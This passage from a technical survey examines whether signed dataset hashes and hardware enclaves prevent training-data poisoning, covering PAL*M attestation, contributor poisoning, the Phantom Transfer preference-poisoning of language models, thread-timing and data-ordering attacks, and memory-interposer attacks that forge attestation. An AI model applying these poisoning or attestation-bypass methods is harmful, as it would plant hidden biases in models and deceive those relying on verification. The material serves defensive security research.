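Here $h(b)$ is the hash of record $b$ as a number, $M_b$ is how many times the program read it, and $q$ is a large prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order. In the real system $q$ has 2,048 bits, but suppose it is 101 and three records have the hashes 5, 7 and 20. Their product is 700, which leaves a remainder of 94 when divided by 101. If the host replaces the last record with one whose hash is 30, the product is 1,050 and the remainder is 40. With a prime of realistic size, an attacker can't feasibly find false records that produce the correct remainder.

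The host could also return genuine records in the wrong places. If the program asks for record 1 and gets record 3, then asks for record 3 and gets record 1, it has still read the same records, so their product is the same. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record together with the number the program asked for. Record 3 hashed with the number 1 gives a different hash from record 3 hashed with its own number, so the swap changes the product.

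The index ties each record to a request but doesn't store the order of the requests. The training program inside the virtual machine sets that order, and the multiset hash is the same for every order.

At the end of training, the virtual machine puts the hashes of the training data, the settings, the model's architecture, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the finished model into a report that the hardware signs. Anyone who trusts Intel and NVIDIA can check which data produced the model without seeing the data or the model. This removes a weakness of the bill of materials, which a dishonest trainer could sign. The host can still feed in false records during the run, but the final hash won't match the approved one, and the user can reject the model. Chantasantitam and colleagues also verified the attestation protocol with an automated prover, assuming the hardware works as described.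 Their threat model excludes physical attacks.

The extra time depends mainly on how much work the program does with each record:

| Task, with the data on disk | Time without PAL\*M | Time with PAL\*M | PAL\*M's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing statistics over BookCorpus | 332 min | 577 min | 42.5% |
| Training GPT-2 on BookCorpus | 401 min | 425 min | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% |
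| Testing the same Llama model on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 11.2% |

BookCorpus is a large collection of text from unpublished books. Hashing takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record whatever the task. Computing statistics takes 3.75 milliseconds per record, so hashing makes that job 74% longer. Training GPT-2 takes 43 milliseconds per record and fine-tuning Llama takes 311, so hashing adds relatively little time to either. Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations, though two of their results slightly exceed that. If the dataset fits in protected memory, PAL\*M can hash it once as it loads, which reduces the overhead for training GPT-2 to 0.014%.

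These comparisons leave out the overhead of the protected hardware itself, because the runs without PAL\*M also used TDX. If the approver signed an ordinary hash of the dataset, someone must also show that this hash and the multiset hash come from the same data. PAL\*M can attest to this, but doing so took 337.5 seconds for a hundredth of BookCorpus. At that rate, the whole collection would take more than nine hours, though the result can be reused for every later run on the same data. Even so, PAL\*M needs far less computation than zero-knowledge proofs of training.

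### Use in practice

The hardware is widely available. Chen, Dethise and colleagues report that all the major cloud providers offer confidential computing, and Chantasantitam and colleagues name Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure as providers of confidential GPUs. There is much less evidence that companies use it to train large models. Chantasantitam and colleagues say only that AI companies are "exploring" confidential virtual machines. One example they cite, a 2025 report by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, is about running finished models.

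Chen, Dethise and colleagues list some commercial uses that are closer to training. AWS Clean Rooms ML and Snowflake Data Clean Rooms protect data and models when companies work together. Papaya serves millions of users with *federated learning*, in which users' devices compute model updates from their private data. The devices compute these updates outside Papaya's enclaves, which then combine them, so attestation of the enclaves doesn't show what data the updates came from.

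PAL\*M's training test used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on a single GPU, while developers of leading language models spread training over thousands. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could attest to its share of the data and that a verifier could multiply the hashes. They leave proofs of distributed training to future work, including how to handle a corrupted machine.

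## Why verified data in an enclave was expected to stop poisoning

To poison a training run, a host has to change something that affects the model. A signed hash of the data and an enclave around the training program seem to leave nothing to change. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. The approved dataset contains no poison.
2. The enclave trains only on data that matches the approved hash.
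3. The host cannot alter the attested code or its memory.
4. The model depends on nothing else that the host controls.

So the host cannot change the model, and the model has learned from clean data.

The reasoning holds if the premises are true. Premises 2 to 4 are enough to show that the host can't change the model, although it can still switch off the machine and leave the user without one. Premise 1 is needed because an enclave will train on poisoned data just as it would on clean data.

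Training has five inputs. The hash check fixes the data, and attestation fixes the code, as well as the settings if the enclave measures them. Premise 4 covers the random seed and the order of the examples, unless the attested program chooses them.

The midpoint classifier, whose threshold is 0 after an honest run on clean data, shows why the argument needs every premise.

If the ten false points at +10 are already in the file when the approver signs it, the threshold is 0.5, with or without an enclave.

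If the file is clean but the program doesn't check it, the host can add the same ten points while passing the file into the enclave. The threshold is again 0.5, which is wrong even though the hardware protected the calculation.

If the program checks the file but the host can write to the program's memory, the host doesn't need to supply false data. After the check, the host can change the lower class's mean from −1 to 0, which also puts the threshold at 0.5.

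Finally, suppose the data, code and memory are secure, but the program finds the lower mean by running SGD from 0 and reads the number of steps from an unprotected file. If the host sets that number to zero, the mean stays at 0 and the threshold is again 0.5.

### Who expected it to work

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues stated the expectation most directly. They considered a user who sends a training job to a cloud service whose operating system may be hostile. They wrote that even then, enclaves "should in theory defeat integrity attacks", because attestation and runtime protection "defeat conventional poisoning attacks".

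In an example from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, the user adds ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, to a private training set. The cloud service would probably supply its own copy of ImageNet to save bandwidth, so the host would provide part of the training data. The researchers still considered conventional poisoning easy to defeat, because the enclave could check the host's copy against a hash signed by a trusted third party, such as the website that distributes ImageNet.

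They described these protections to present an attack that gets around them by exploiting a failure of premise 4. Their statement about conventional attacks is also too broad. The six papers they cite as examples include the attacks on SpamBayes and on the worm detector Polygraph, in which a contributor's poison arrives through normal channels and would be approved with everything else. The four premises do support a narrower claim they make elsewhere, that attestation prevents attacks that modify the training set the user supplied.

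In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), Stokes, England and Kane expected hashes to prevent poisoning without an enclave around the training run. Their system, VAMP, gives every dataset, program and model a signed *manifest*, a description that includes hashes of the contents. The trainer checks the data and software against their manifests, trains the model, and publishes a manifest for it so that users can trace it back to its sources.

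Stokes and colleagues contrast this with statistical methods of detecting poison, which miss some attacks and raise false alarms. They write that if hashes authenticate the data, software and model, "the system's integrity is assured". They consider attacks by insiders who alter a dataset and outsiders who intercept it on its way to the trainer. They assume that every computer's operating system is secure, so they don't consider a dishonest host. An enclave would make that assumption unnecessary for the training machine.

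*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) similarly proposes that each stage of the training pipeline sign its output, and that the trainer stop if the dataset doesn't match the signed root of a hash tree. But the pipeline builds the tree only after computing the features, so a label that was already false will pass the check.

The industry has made the same case to customers. In an undated white paper, Intel, which sells the hardware, lists data poisoning among the threats its technology helps mitigate, in part by letting companies train "only on verifiably unmodified inputs". It also names third-party data sources as one route for poison, but a dishonest supplier's data can arrive unmodified and still be poisoned. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* (Bursell, 2025) also presents attestation as a way to protect AI systems end to end, including against manipulation of training data. Bursell directs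 the Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation project.

### Which attacks the protections stop

Whether the argument covers an attack depends mainly on when the poison enters the data. The table below assumes that the approver signed a hash of the complete dataset, including labels, and that premises 2 to 4 hold whenever the trainer uses an enclave.

| Attack | When the poison enters | Does a signed hash alone stop it? | Does a signed hash with an enclave stop it? |
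|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary and focused attacks on SpamBayes | Before approval, by email | No | No |
| Red herrings and fake messages sent to Polygraph | Before approval, in network traffic | No | No |
| Optimised points added to an SVM's training set | Before approval if a contributor adds them, after it if a host does | Only if they arrive after approval and the host is honest | Only if they arrive after approval |
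| BadNets backdoor planted during outsourced training | After approval | No, because the host can bypass the check | Yes |
| Sunglasses backdoor added by an insider who collects the data | Before approval | No | No |
| Clean-label images left on the web | Before approval | No | No |
| Split-view poisoning through expired domains | After the publisher compiles the list | Yes, if the hash covers the images and the host is honest | Yes, if the hash covers the images |
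| Frontrunning a Wikipedia snapshot | Before approval | No | No |
| 250 poisoned documents in a language model's web data | Before approval | No | No |
| Alteration of the approved file by an intruder in storage | After approval | Yes, if the host is honest | Yes |
| Poison in one participant's share of a joint dataset | Before approval | No | No |

The enclave helps most against BadNets. With an attested program, attested settings and an approved dataset, the host can no longer add mislabelled images, adjust the settings or change the weights. The customer still needs a hash of the finished model, as in Chiron, to check that the host returned the right one.

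Stopping a host is valuable because a host can do far more to a dataset than a contributor can. But a contributor can attack a spam filter without a host's powers. The emails in a dictionary attack really are spam, so the victim has no obvious reason to leave them out. Once the victim approves them, the enclave guarantees that the filter is trained on all of them.

### Warnings already in print

Some researchers had treated enclaves and poisoning as separate problems from the start. In *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI*, Stoica, Song and colleagues (2017) listed nine research topics, with secure enclaves fourth and adversarial learning, which includes poisoning, fifth. They explained that an attacker can corrupt a system's decisions by taking control of the system or by altering only its inputs. Enclaves make it harder to take control, but they don't stop altered inputs that arrive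 through an accepted channel.

The group knew both subjects well. Dawn Song had helped develop the attacks on Polygraph, and Anthony Joseph had worked on the attacks on SpamBayes. To counter poisoning, Stoica and colleagues called for better detection of poisoned data and learning algorithms that can tolerate it. They also suggested recording where data came from, so that developers could trace a fraudulent source, remove its examples and redo the decisions that depended on them.

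They considered systems that retrain periodically particularly vulnerable if the new data comes from unreliable sources. Frequent retraining also makes premise 1 harder to satisfy. A spam filter that retrains every week needs a newly approved dataset every week, so someone has to either judge all the new emails or approve them unread.

In 2020, the year Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues published their paper, Berghoff wrote that verifying the training procedure "does not in itself prevent poisoning attacks" and called verification one building block of a solution. Berghoff thought that checking the data entirely by hand was usually unrealistic, and that the automatic methods of the time were too unreliable against sophisticated attacks.

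*Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) surveys nearly 40 systems that use enclaves or similar hardware for machine learning. Its comparison includes a code for protection against data poisoning, but none of the systems has it. About half have the code for protection against model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model or its updates instead of the data.

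Mo and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to what they call an uncontrolled input space, because someone can change the data or its labels before they reach the enclave. Like Berghoff, they suggest hashing and signing data as soon as a sensor produces it, perhaps inside an enclave. But supervised learning also needs labels, which often come from people, and the sensor's signature on a photograph can't show that an annotator labelled it correctly.

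An attacker can also change what the sensor records. A secure camera would still sign a photograph of a stop sign with a Post-it note on it. Mo and colleagues suggest running poison detectors inside enclaves, but regard protecting inputs as an open research question.

### Poison from an approved participant

*Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Hayes and Ohrimenko, 2019) studies a case in which only premise 1 fails. A small number of organisations pool their data on a server that runs honestly, for example inside an enclave. Each organisation can inspect the training code and attest the server before uploading anything, but none can see the others' data. Ohrimenko had already helped to design one of the first enclave systems for joint training.

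Suppose several banks train a shared model to assess mortgage applications. One bank alters some of its records to link a particular gender or race with rejection. The other banks then turn away more of these customers, who may go to the dishonest bank instead. This attack differs from a backdoor with a secret trigger because the attribute occurs naturally in the other banks' data.

The attacker creates the false link by taking a genuine record, setting the chosen attribute and changing the label. The server releases the joint model to a participant only if it makes fewer errors on that participant's validation data than a model trained on the participant's data alone. An attacker who supplied only junk data would therefore risk not receiving the joint model.

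The experimenters divided each of three datasets among ten participants, one of them malicious. They measured how often the model gave the attacker's label to validation records with the chosen attribute:

| Data | False link | No altered records | 5% altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal records | Black people and a low level of education | 0% | 22% |
| Credit card records | Single men and missed payments | 11% | 23% |
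| Newsgroup posts | The word "computer" and baseball | 0% | 37% |

These are averages over 50 runs. In each dataset, 5% of the training records is about half of one participant's share. The joint model was still more accurate overall than a model trained on one participant's data, so the server would have released it. Hayes and Ohrimenko report that checking accuracy and comparing the participants' data helped but did not reliably detect or remove the contamination.

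They had more success with a training method that discourages the model from learning patterns specific to one participant. It reduced the effect of the attack without requiring the defender to know the attacker's identity or chosen attribute and label. An enclave could run this method and attest that it had done so, but the protection against poison would come from the method.

Replacing the enclave with cryptography doesn't stop poisoning either. *Secure multi-party computation* uses cryptographic protocols to let several parties train a model together without revealing their data to one another. *SafeNet* (2022) points out that the usual security definition for this kind of training doesn't account for data owners who contribute poison. The poison is also hard to find because no party can see the others' data.

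### Approving the right data

Buying data from a trustworthy source may not be enough to satisfy Premise 1. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) warn in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that even a trusted supplier's dataset may have been attacked earlier. They also note that up to 30% of the labels in a dataset may be wrong by accident. In such a dataset, a false label is little evidence of an attack.

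Some poison has no false labels or suspicious content to find. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a language model to give short answers and to love a particular person, country or religion, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The model then answered ordinary requests from a public set of 52,000. The researchers removed every answer that mentioned the target or showed any detectable fondness for it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. For example, the model answered "59°" when asked to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

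Other language models trained on these answers still acquired the preference. In one set of tests with 20,000 training examples, the attack's success rate in promoting Reagan was 6% for Gemma 4, 74% for Llama 3.1 and 96% for Qwen3. It was zero for all three after training on clean answers.

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, and none stopped the attack consistently. In one, a language model that knew the target and the exact method looked for poisoned answers. In another, a language model paraphrased every answer in the dataset. They also trained a classifier to sort samples into five groups, one clean and four with different targets. It was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

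In the main tests, every answer in the dataset came from the biased model. Success depended on the share of poisoned answers, not their number, unlike in the experiments where 250 documents were enough. The attack therefore suits a supplier of a whole dataset better than someone who controls a few web pages. Audits of the finished models sometimes revealed the attack, but they worked less well when a password activated the preference.

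Another way to detect poison is to compare each new example with a small set already verified as clean. Premise 1 then applies to the smaller set, which has to be almost entirely clean. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests in which five such defences all failed when the attacker had poisoned less than 1% of the verified set. *SAGE* proposes using confirmed examples of poison as well as clean ones, so the reference set no longer has to be free of poison. Someone still has to label those examples correctly, but there are far fewer of them than in a full training set.

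## What can alter a model when the data is verified

Suppose the approver has removed all the poison, and the enclave checks every record against the signed root. The host can no longer change the examples, but it may still influence the order in which they arrive and when parts of the training program run. Both can affect the finished model. Premise 4, that the model depends on nothing else the host controls, can therefore fail even if the hardware works perfectly.

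### Threads that don't wait for one another

Ordinary SGD finishes each step before starting the next. In *asynchronous SGD*, several threads share one set of weights and don't wait for each other. Each thread reads the weights, computes a gradient on its own batch, and applies its update as soon as it is ready. Other threads may have changed the weights in the meantime, so the update can be *stale*, meaning it was computed from weights that are no longer current. Training still works because the threads normally run at similar speeds, so their updates are only slightly out of date. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues cite systems from Google and Microsoft that used this method on tens to thousands of processors.

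The midpoint classifier shows why timing matters. Suppose all 100 lower-class points are at −1, the estimate $m$ of their mean starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. Twenty ordinary steps bring $m$ to about −0.88. If twenty threads all read $m$ while it is still 0, each computes a change of −0.1, and together they move $m$ to −2. More training would return $m$ to −1, but if training ends then, the threshold is −0.5 instead of 0, even though every point is genuine and every thread computed its change correctly.

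Even with attestation and memory protection, the host schedules an enclave's threads, and that scheduling affects an asynchronous training run. The enclave system Chiron trains asynchronously.

### The 2020 experiments

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues showed that badly timed updates could bias an image classifier towards a particular answer. In their set-up, the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.001 during training, so an update that a thread began early and applied at the end could be about 100 times as large as the updates around it.

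The bias came from random batches, which sometimes contain many more examples of one class than of the others and so push the model towards that class. Later batches normally correct this, but there is no time for this if the push comes from an oversized update just before training ends. A variant of the attack uses many small stale updates instead of a few large ones, so it doesn't depend on an old learning rate, but it needs many more threads.

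The experimenters used ResNet-18, a standard network, and CIFAR-10, whose images fall into ten equally common classes. The original model gave each label to about 10% of the validation images and was more than 90% accurate. The attack raised the share given a label the experimenters chose to as much as 40%. In the settings they considered practical, that share averaged between 11% and 37% over ten runs. The effect was weakest with batches of 128 images (11–17%), because large random batches are seldom very unbalanced. An indiscriminate version of the attack could reduce the model's accuracy to that of an untrained one.

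This is much cruder than a backdoor. Only 10% of the validation images belong to the chosen class, so a model that gives that label to 37% of them must be wrong about at least 27% of the images. A customer with a private test set would notice, though they might blame an unlucky run.

The accuracy figures also come from ordinary runs in PyTorch, a widely used training library, and not from an enclave. The experimenters started from a trained model and had the program itself apply the harmful updates. They tested only the hardware assumptions on a processor with SGX, using a separate prototype that didn't compute gradients or train a model. It confirmed that a hostile operating system could pause an enclave's threads and recognise an unbalanced batch from the program's memory use. The study did not include a complete attack on a model training inside an enclave, and no public software for asynchronous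 training in SGX existed at the time.

Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. In a TDX virtual machine, the operating system that schedules the threads is inside the protected area, but the host still decides when each virtual processor runs. The 2020 experiments didn't test how much influence this control would give an attacker.

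Earlier researchers used thread timing to exploit programming mistakes in enclaves. Asynchronous SGD is vulnerable even without such mistakes, because it is designed to let threads overwrite one another's work. Mo and colleagues include thread scheduling among the attacks on the integrity of machine learning.

### The order of the examples

The host also delivers the records that a program reads from disk. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, studied what happens when someone supplies genuine records in a harmful order. After an epoch of $N$ steps, the weights are approximately

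$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2 \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{k<j} \nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\, \nabla L_k(\theta_1)$$

where $L_j$ is the loss on batch $j$ and $\nabla^2 L_j$ is its matrix of second derivatives. The first sum includes every batch once, so it is the same in any order. The second pairs each batch with the batches before it, so it depends on the order. With random batches these effects are usually modest, but an attacker can choose an order that makes them large.

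Suppose the lower class has 50 points at −1.5 and 50 at −0.5, and SGD takes them one at a time with a learning rate of 0.1. In a random order, $m$ usually ends near the true mean of −1. If all the points at −1.5 come first, $m$ ends at about −0.505, because each step reduces the influence of all the earlier ones by a tenth. The threshold is then about 0.25, almost exactly what it would be if someone had deleted the points at −1.5, even though the program has used every approved record exactly once.

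Shumailov and colleagues tried four harmful orders on two image collections and a set of news articles. These are the ranges of test accuracy:

| Data | Normal training | Whole batches in a harmful order | Individual examples rearranged between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 78–80% | 26–31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76% | 51–54% | 18–31% |
| AG News | 91% | 90–92% | 57–89% |

The last column overstates the image classifiers' performance because it gives the best model from each run. That model always came from the first epoch, when the attacker was only observing the data. After that epoch, the classifiers did little better than guessing. When the program formed new batches every epoch, reordering whole batches did much less harm, reducing CIFAR-10 accuracy by less than two percentage points. In another test, a single epoch in a harmful order affected accuracy for more than 90 further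 epochs.

Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only genuine images, by choosing batches that changed the weights much as poisoned ones would. With a trigger pattern that spanned the whole image, the backdoor worked 69–91% of the time when the attacker could see the model and 49–68% when the attacker couldn't. A trigger made of white lines worked at most 34% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. The researchers describe this as reordering, but the batches could repeat some images and omit others, so counting how often the program uses each record could expose the attack.

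The attacker in these experiments could read the examples. A host that stores only encrypted records would find it much harder to tell which order does the most damage, unless part of the dataset is public.

### Taking timing and order away from the host

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness used to form their batches came from. An enclave can get a seed from the processor's random number generator and compute the data order itself, so the host can't choose it. The PyTorch code in the 2020 experiments used a fixed public seed, which let anyone predict the batches.

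The enclave must also check that the host returns the records it requested. PAL\*M does this by hashing each record with its index. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that, without this check, reordering the records could affect properties such as a model's fairness.

Neither data verification nor an enclave controls the threads, so the host can still delay them. In *synchronous* training, all the threads compute gradients from the same weights, and the program waits for every thread before making one combined update. Delaying a thread therefore slows the whole run but doesn't make any update stale. The disadvantage is that every step takes as long as the slowest thread.

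Partial measures require less waiting but don't stop every form of the attack. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest making threads wait for one another at the end of each epoch, which stops them from carrying an old learning rate into later epochs. Keeping the learning rate on a central server has a similar effect. Neither measure prevents the variant that uses many small stale updates. Methods designed to tolerate faulty threads usually assume that only a limited number are faulty, but a host can delay all of them.

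Replay can reveal the effects of bad timing, but only if the original run was repeatable. The log that Berghoff proposed lists the examples used at each step but not the timing of threads, so it isn't enough to repeat an asynchronous run. Cyclades, an asynchronous method that gives repeatable results, relies on sparse data, in which most values are zero. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider it unsuitable for neural networks.

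| Measure | What it prevents or detects | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed generated inside the enclave | The host choosing the order | False answers from the disk, and thread timing | Very little |
| Records bound to their index | The host returning a different record from the one requested | Thread timing | 1.4–5.6% of the total time in PAL\*M's training tests |
| Synchronous updates | Stale weights and learning rates | The order of the examples | Waiting for the slowest thread at every step |
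| Deterministic training with full replay | Any departure from the declared run that changes the result | Poison in the declared data | A second run, and often slower arithmetic |

The first three measures work well together because they address different things the host could change. A host might still restart a run repeatedly, hoping for a more useful seed, so the user should treat abandoned runs as suspicious.

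Developers usually pretrain large language models synchronously, with many GPUs combining their gradients before each update, although the leading companies publish little about their largest runs. The 2020 attack would not apply directly to such a run. Stale weights are more common in other kinds of training. Some reinforcement-learning systems generate answers with slightly old weights while other chips update the model. Some federated-learning systems apply updates in groups as they arrive, to avoid waiting for the slowest devices.

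### When the hardware fails

An enclave can enforce these measures only if premise 3 holds and the host can't alter the attested code or its memory. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several ways to break that protection on Intel and AMD server processors.

Some of the attacks use an *interposer*, a small circuit board inserted between a memory module and the rest of the computer. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two attacks from 2025, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, to a shared weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. As long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Fixing this requires changing the processor's encryption hardware.

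TEE.fail works with equipment that costs less than $1,000. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines. The attack only reads memory, but it matters for poisoning because someone with a stolen key can sign a false report that an approved program trained on approved data. The researchers also showed they could run GPU work outside the protected environment and still pass NVIDIA's attestation.

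*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that can change protected memory. An interposer built from $159 in parts makes a memory module silently ignore some writes. The processor then reads old contents as if they were current, because newer designs lack the original SGX's check for outdated data.

On Intel TDX, the researchers gave a virtual machine under their control the same measurement as a legitimate one. In a training run, this would let a host replace the approved program with one that adds the ten false points, and the user's attestation check would still succeed. PAL\*M runs on TDX and isn't designed to withstand this attack.

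Other attacks need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can interfere with AMD SEV-SNP's startup so that the processor doesn't properly set up some memory protections. The hypervisor can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, or forge valid attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts a root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

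Attestation can also fail to protect a connection even when the report is genuine. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine after the user had checked a legitimate one. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The attack works because the protocol checks which software is running but not where. A user who relied on it could send a compromised machine the keys to their training data.

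### What the vendors exclude

Intel and AMD don't regard the physical attacks as failures of their products. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirms that the company considers such attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Arm also called physical attacks out of scope in response to Battering RAM, as The Hacker News (2025) reported.

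AMD also excludes some software attacks. In *TDXRay*, AMD responds to a method of tracing which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses, and classes the techniques as known and outside SEV-SNP's scope. Such traces can matter for training integrity, because the host in the 2020 SGX prototype used memory patterns to recognise unbalanced batches.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. The strength of this objection depends on who controls the server. The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks makes little difference to a user whose cloud server is taken over by an intruder in another country, because that intruder can't install an interposer. But a cloud company can install one in its own servers, and De Meulemeester and colleagues add that a technician could do so in one brief visit,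 or someone could tamper with the hardware during delivery.

*TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. But the guards usually work for the cloud company, so they offer little protection if the company is dishonest. A user worried about this could ask someone else to replay the training run on separate hardware. Replay takes far more computation than checking an attestation report, but it doesn't rely on the machine that trained the model.
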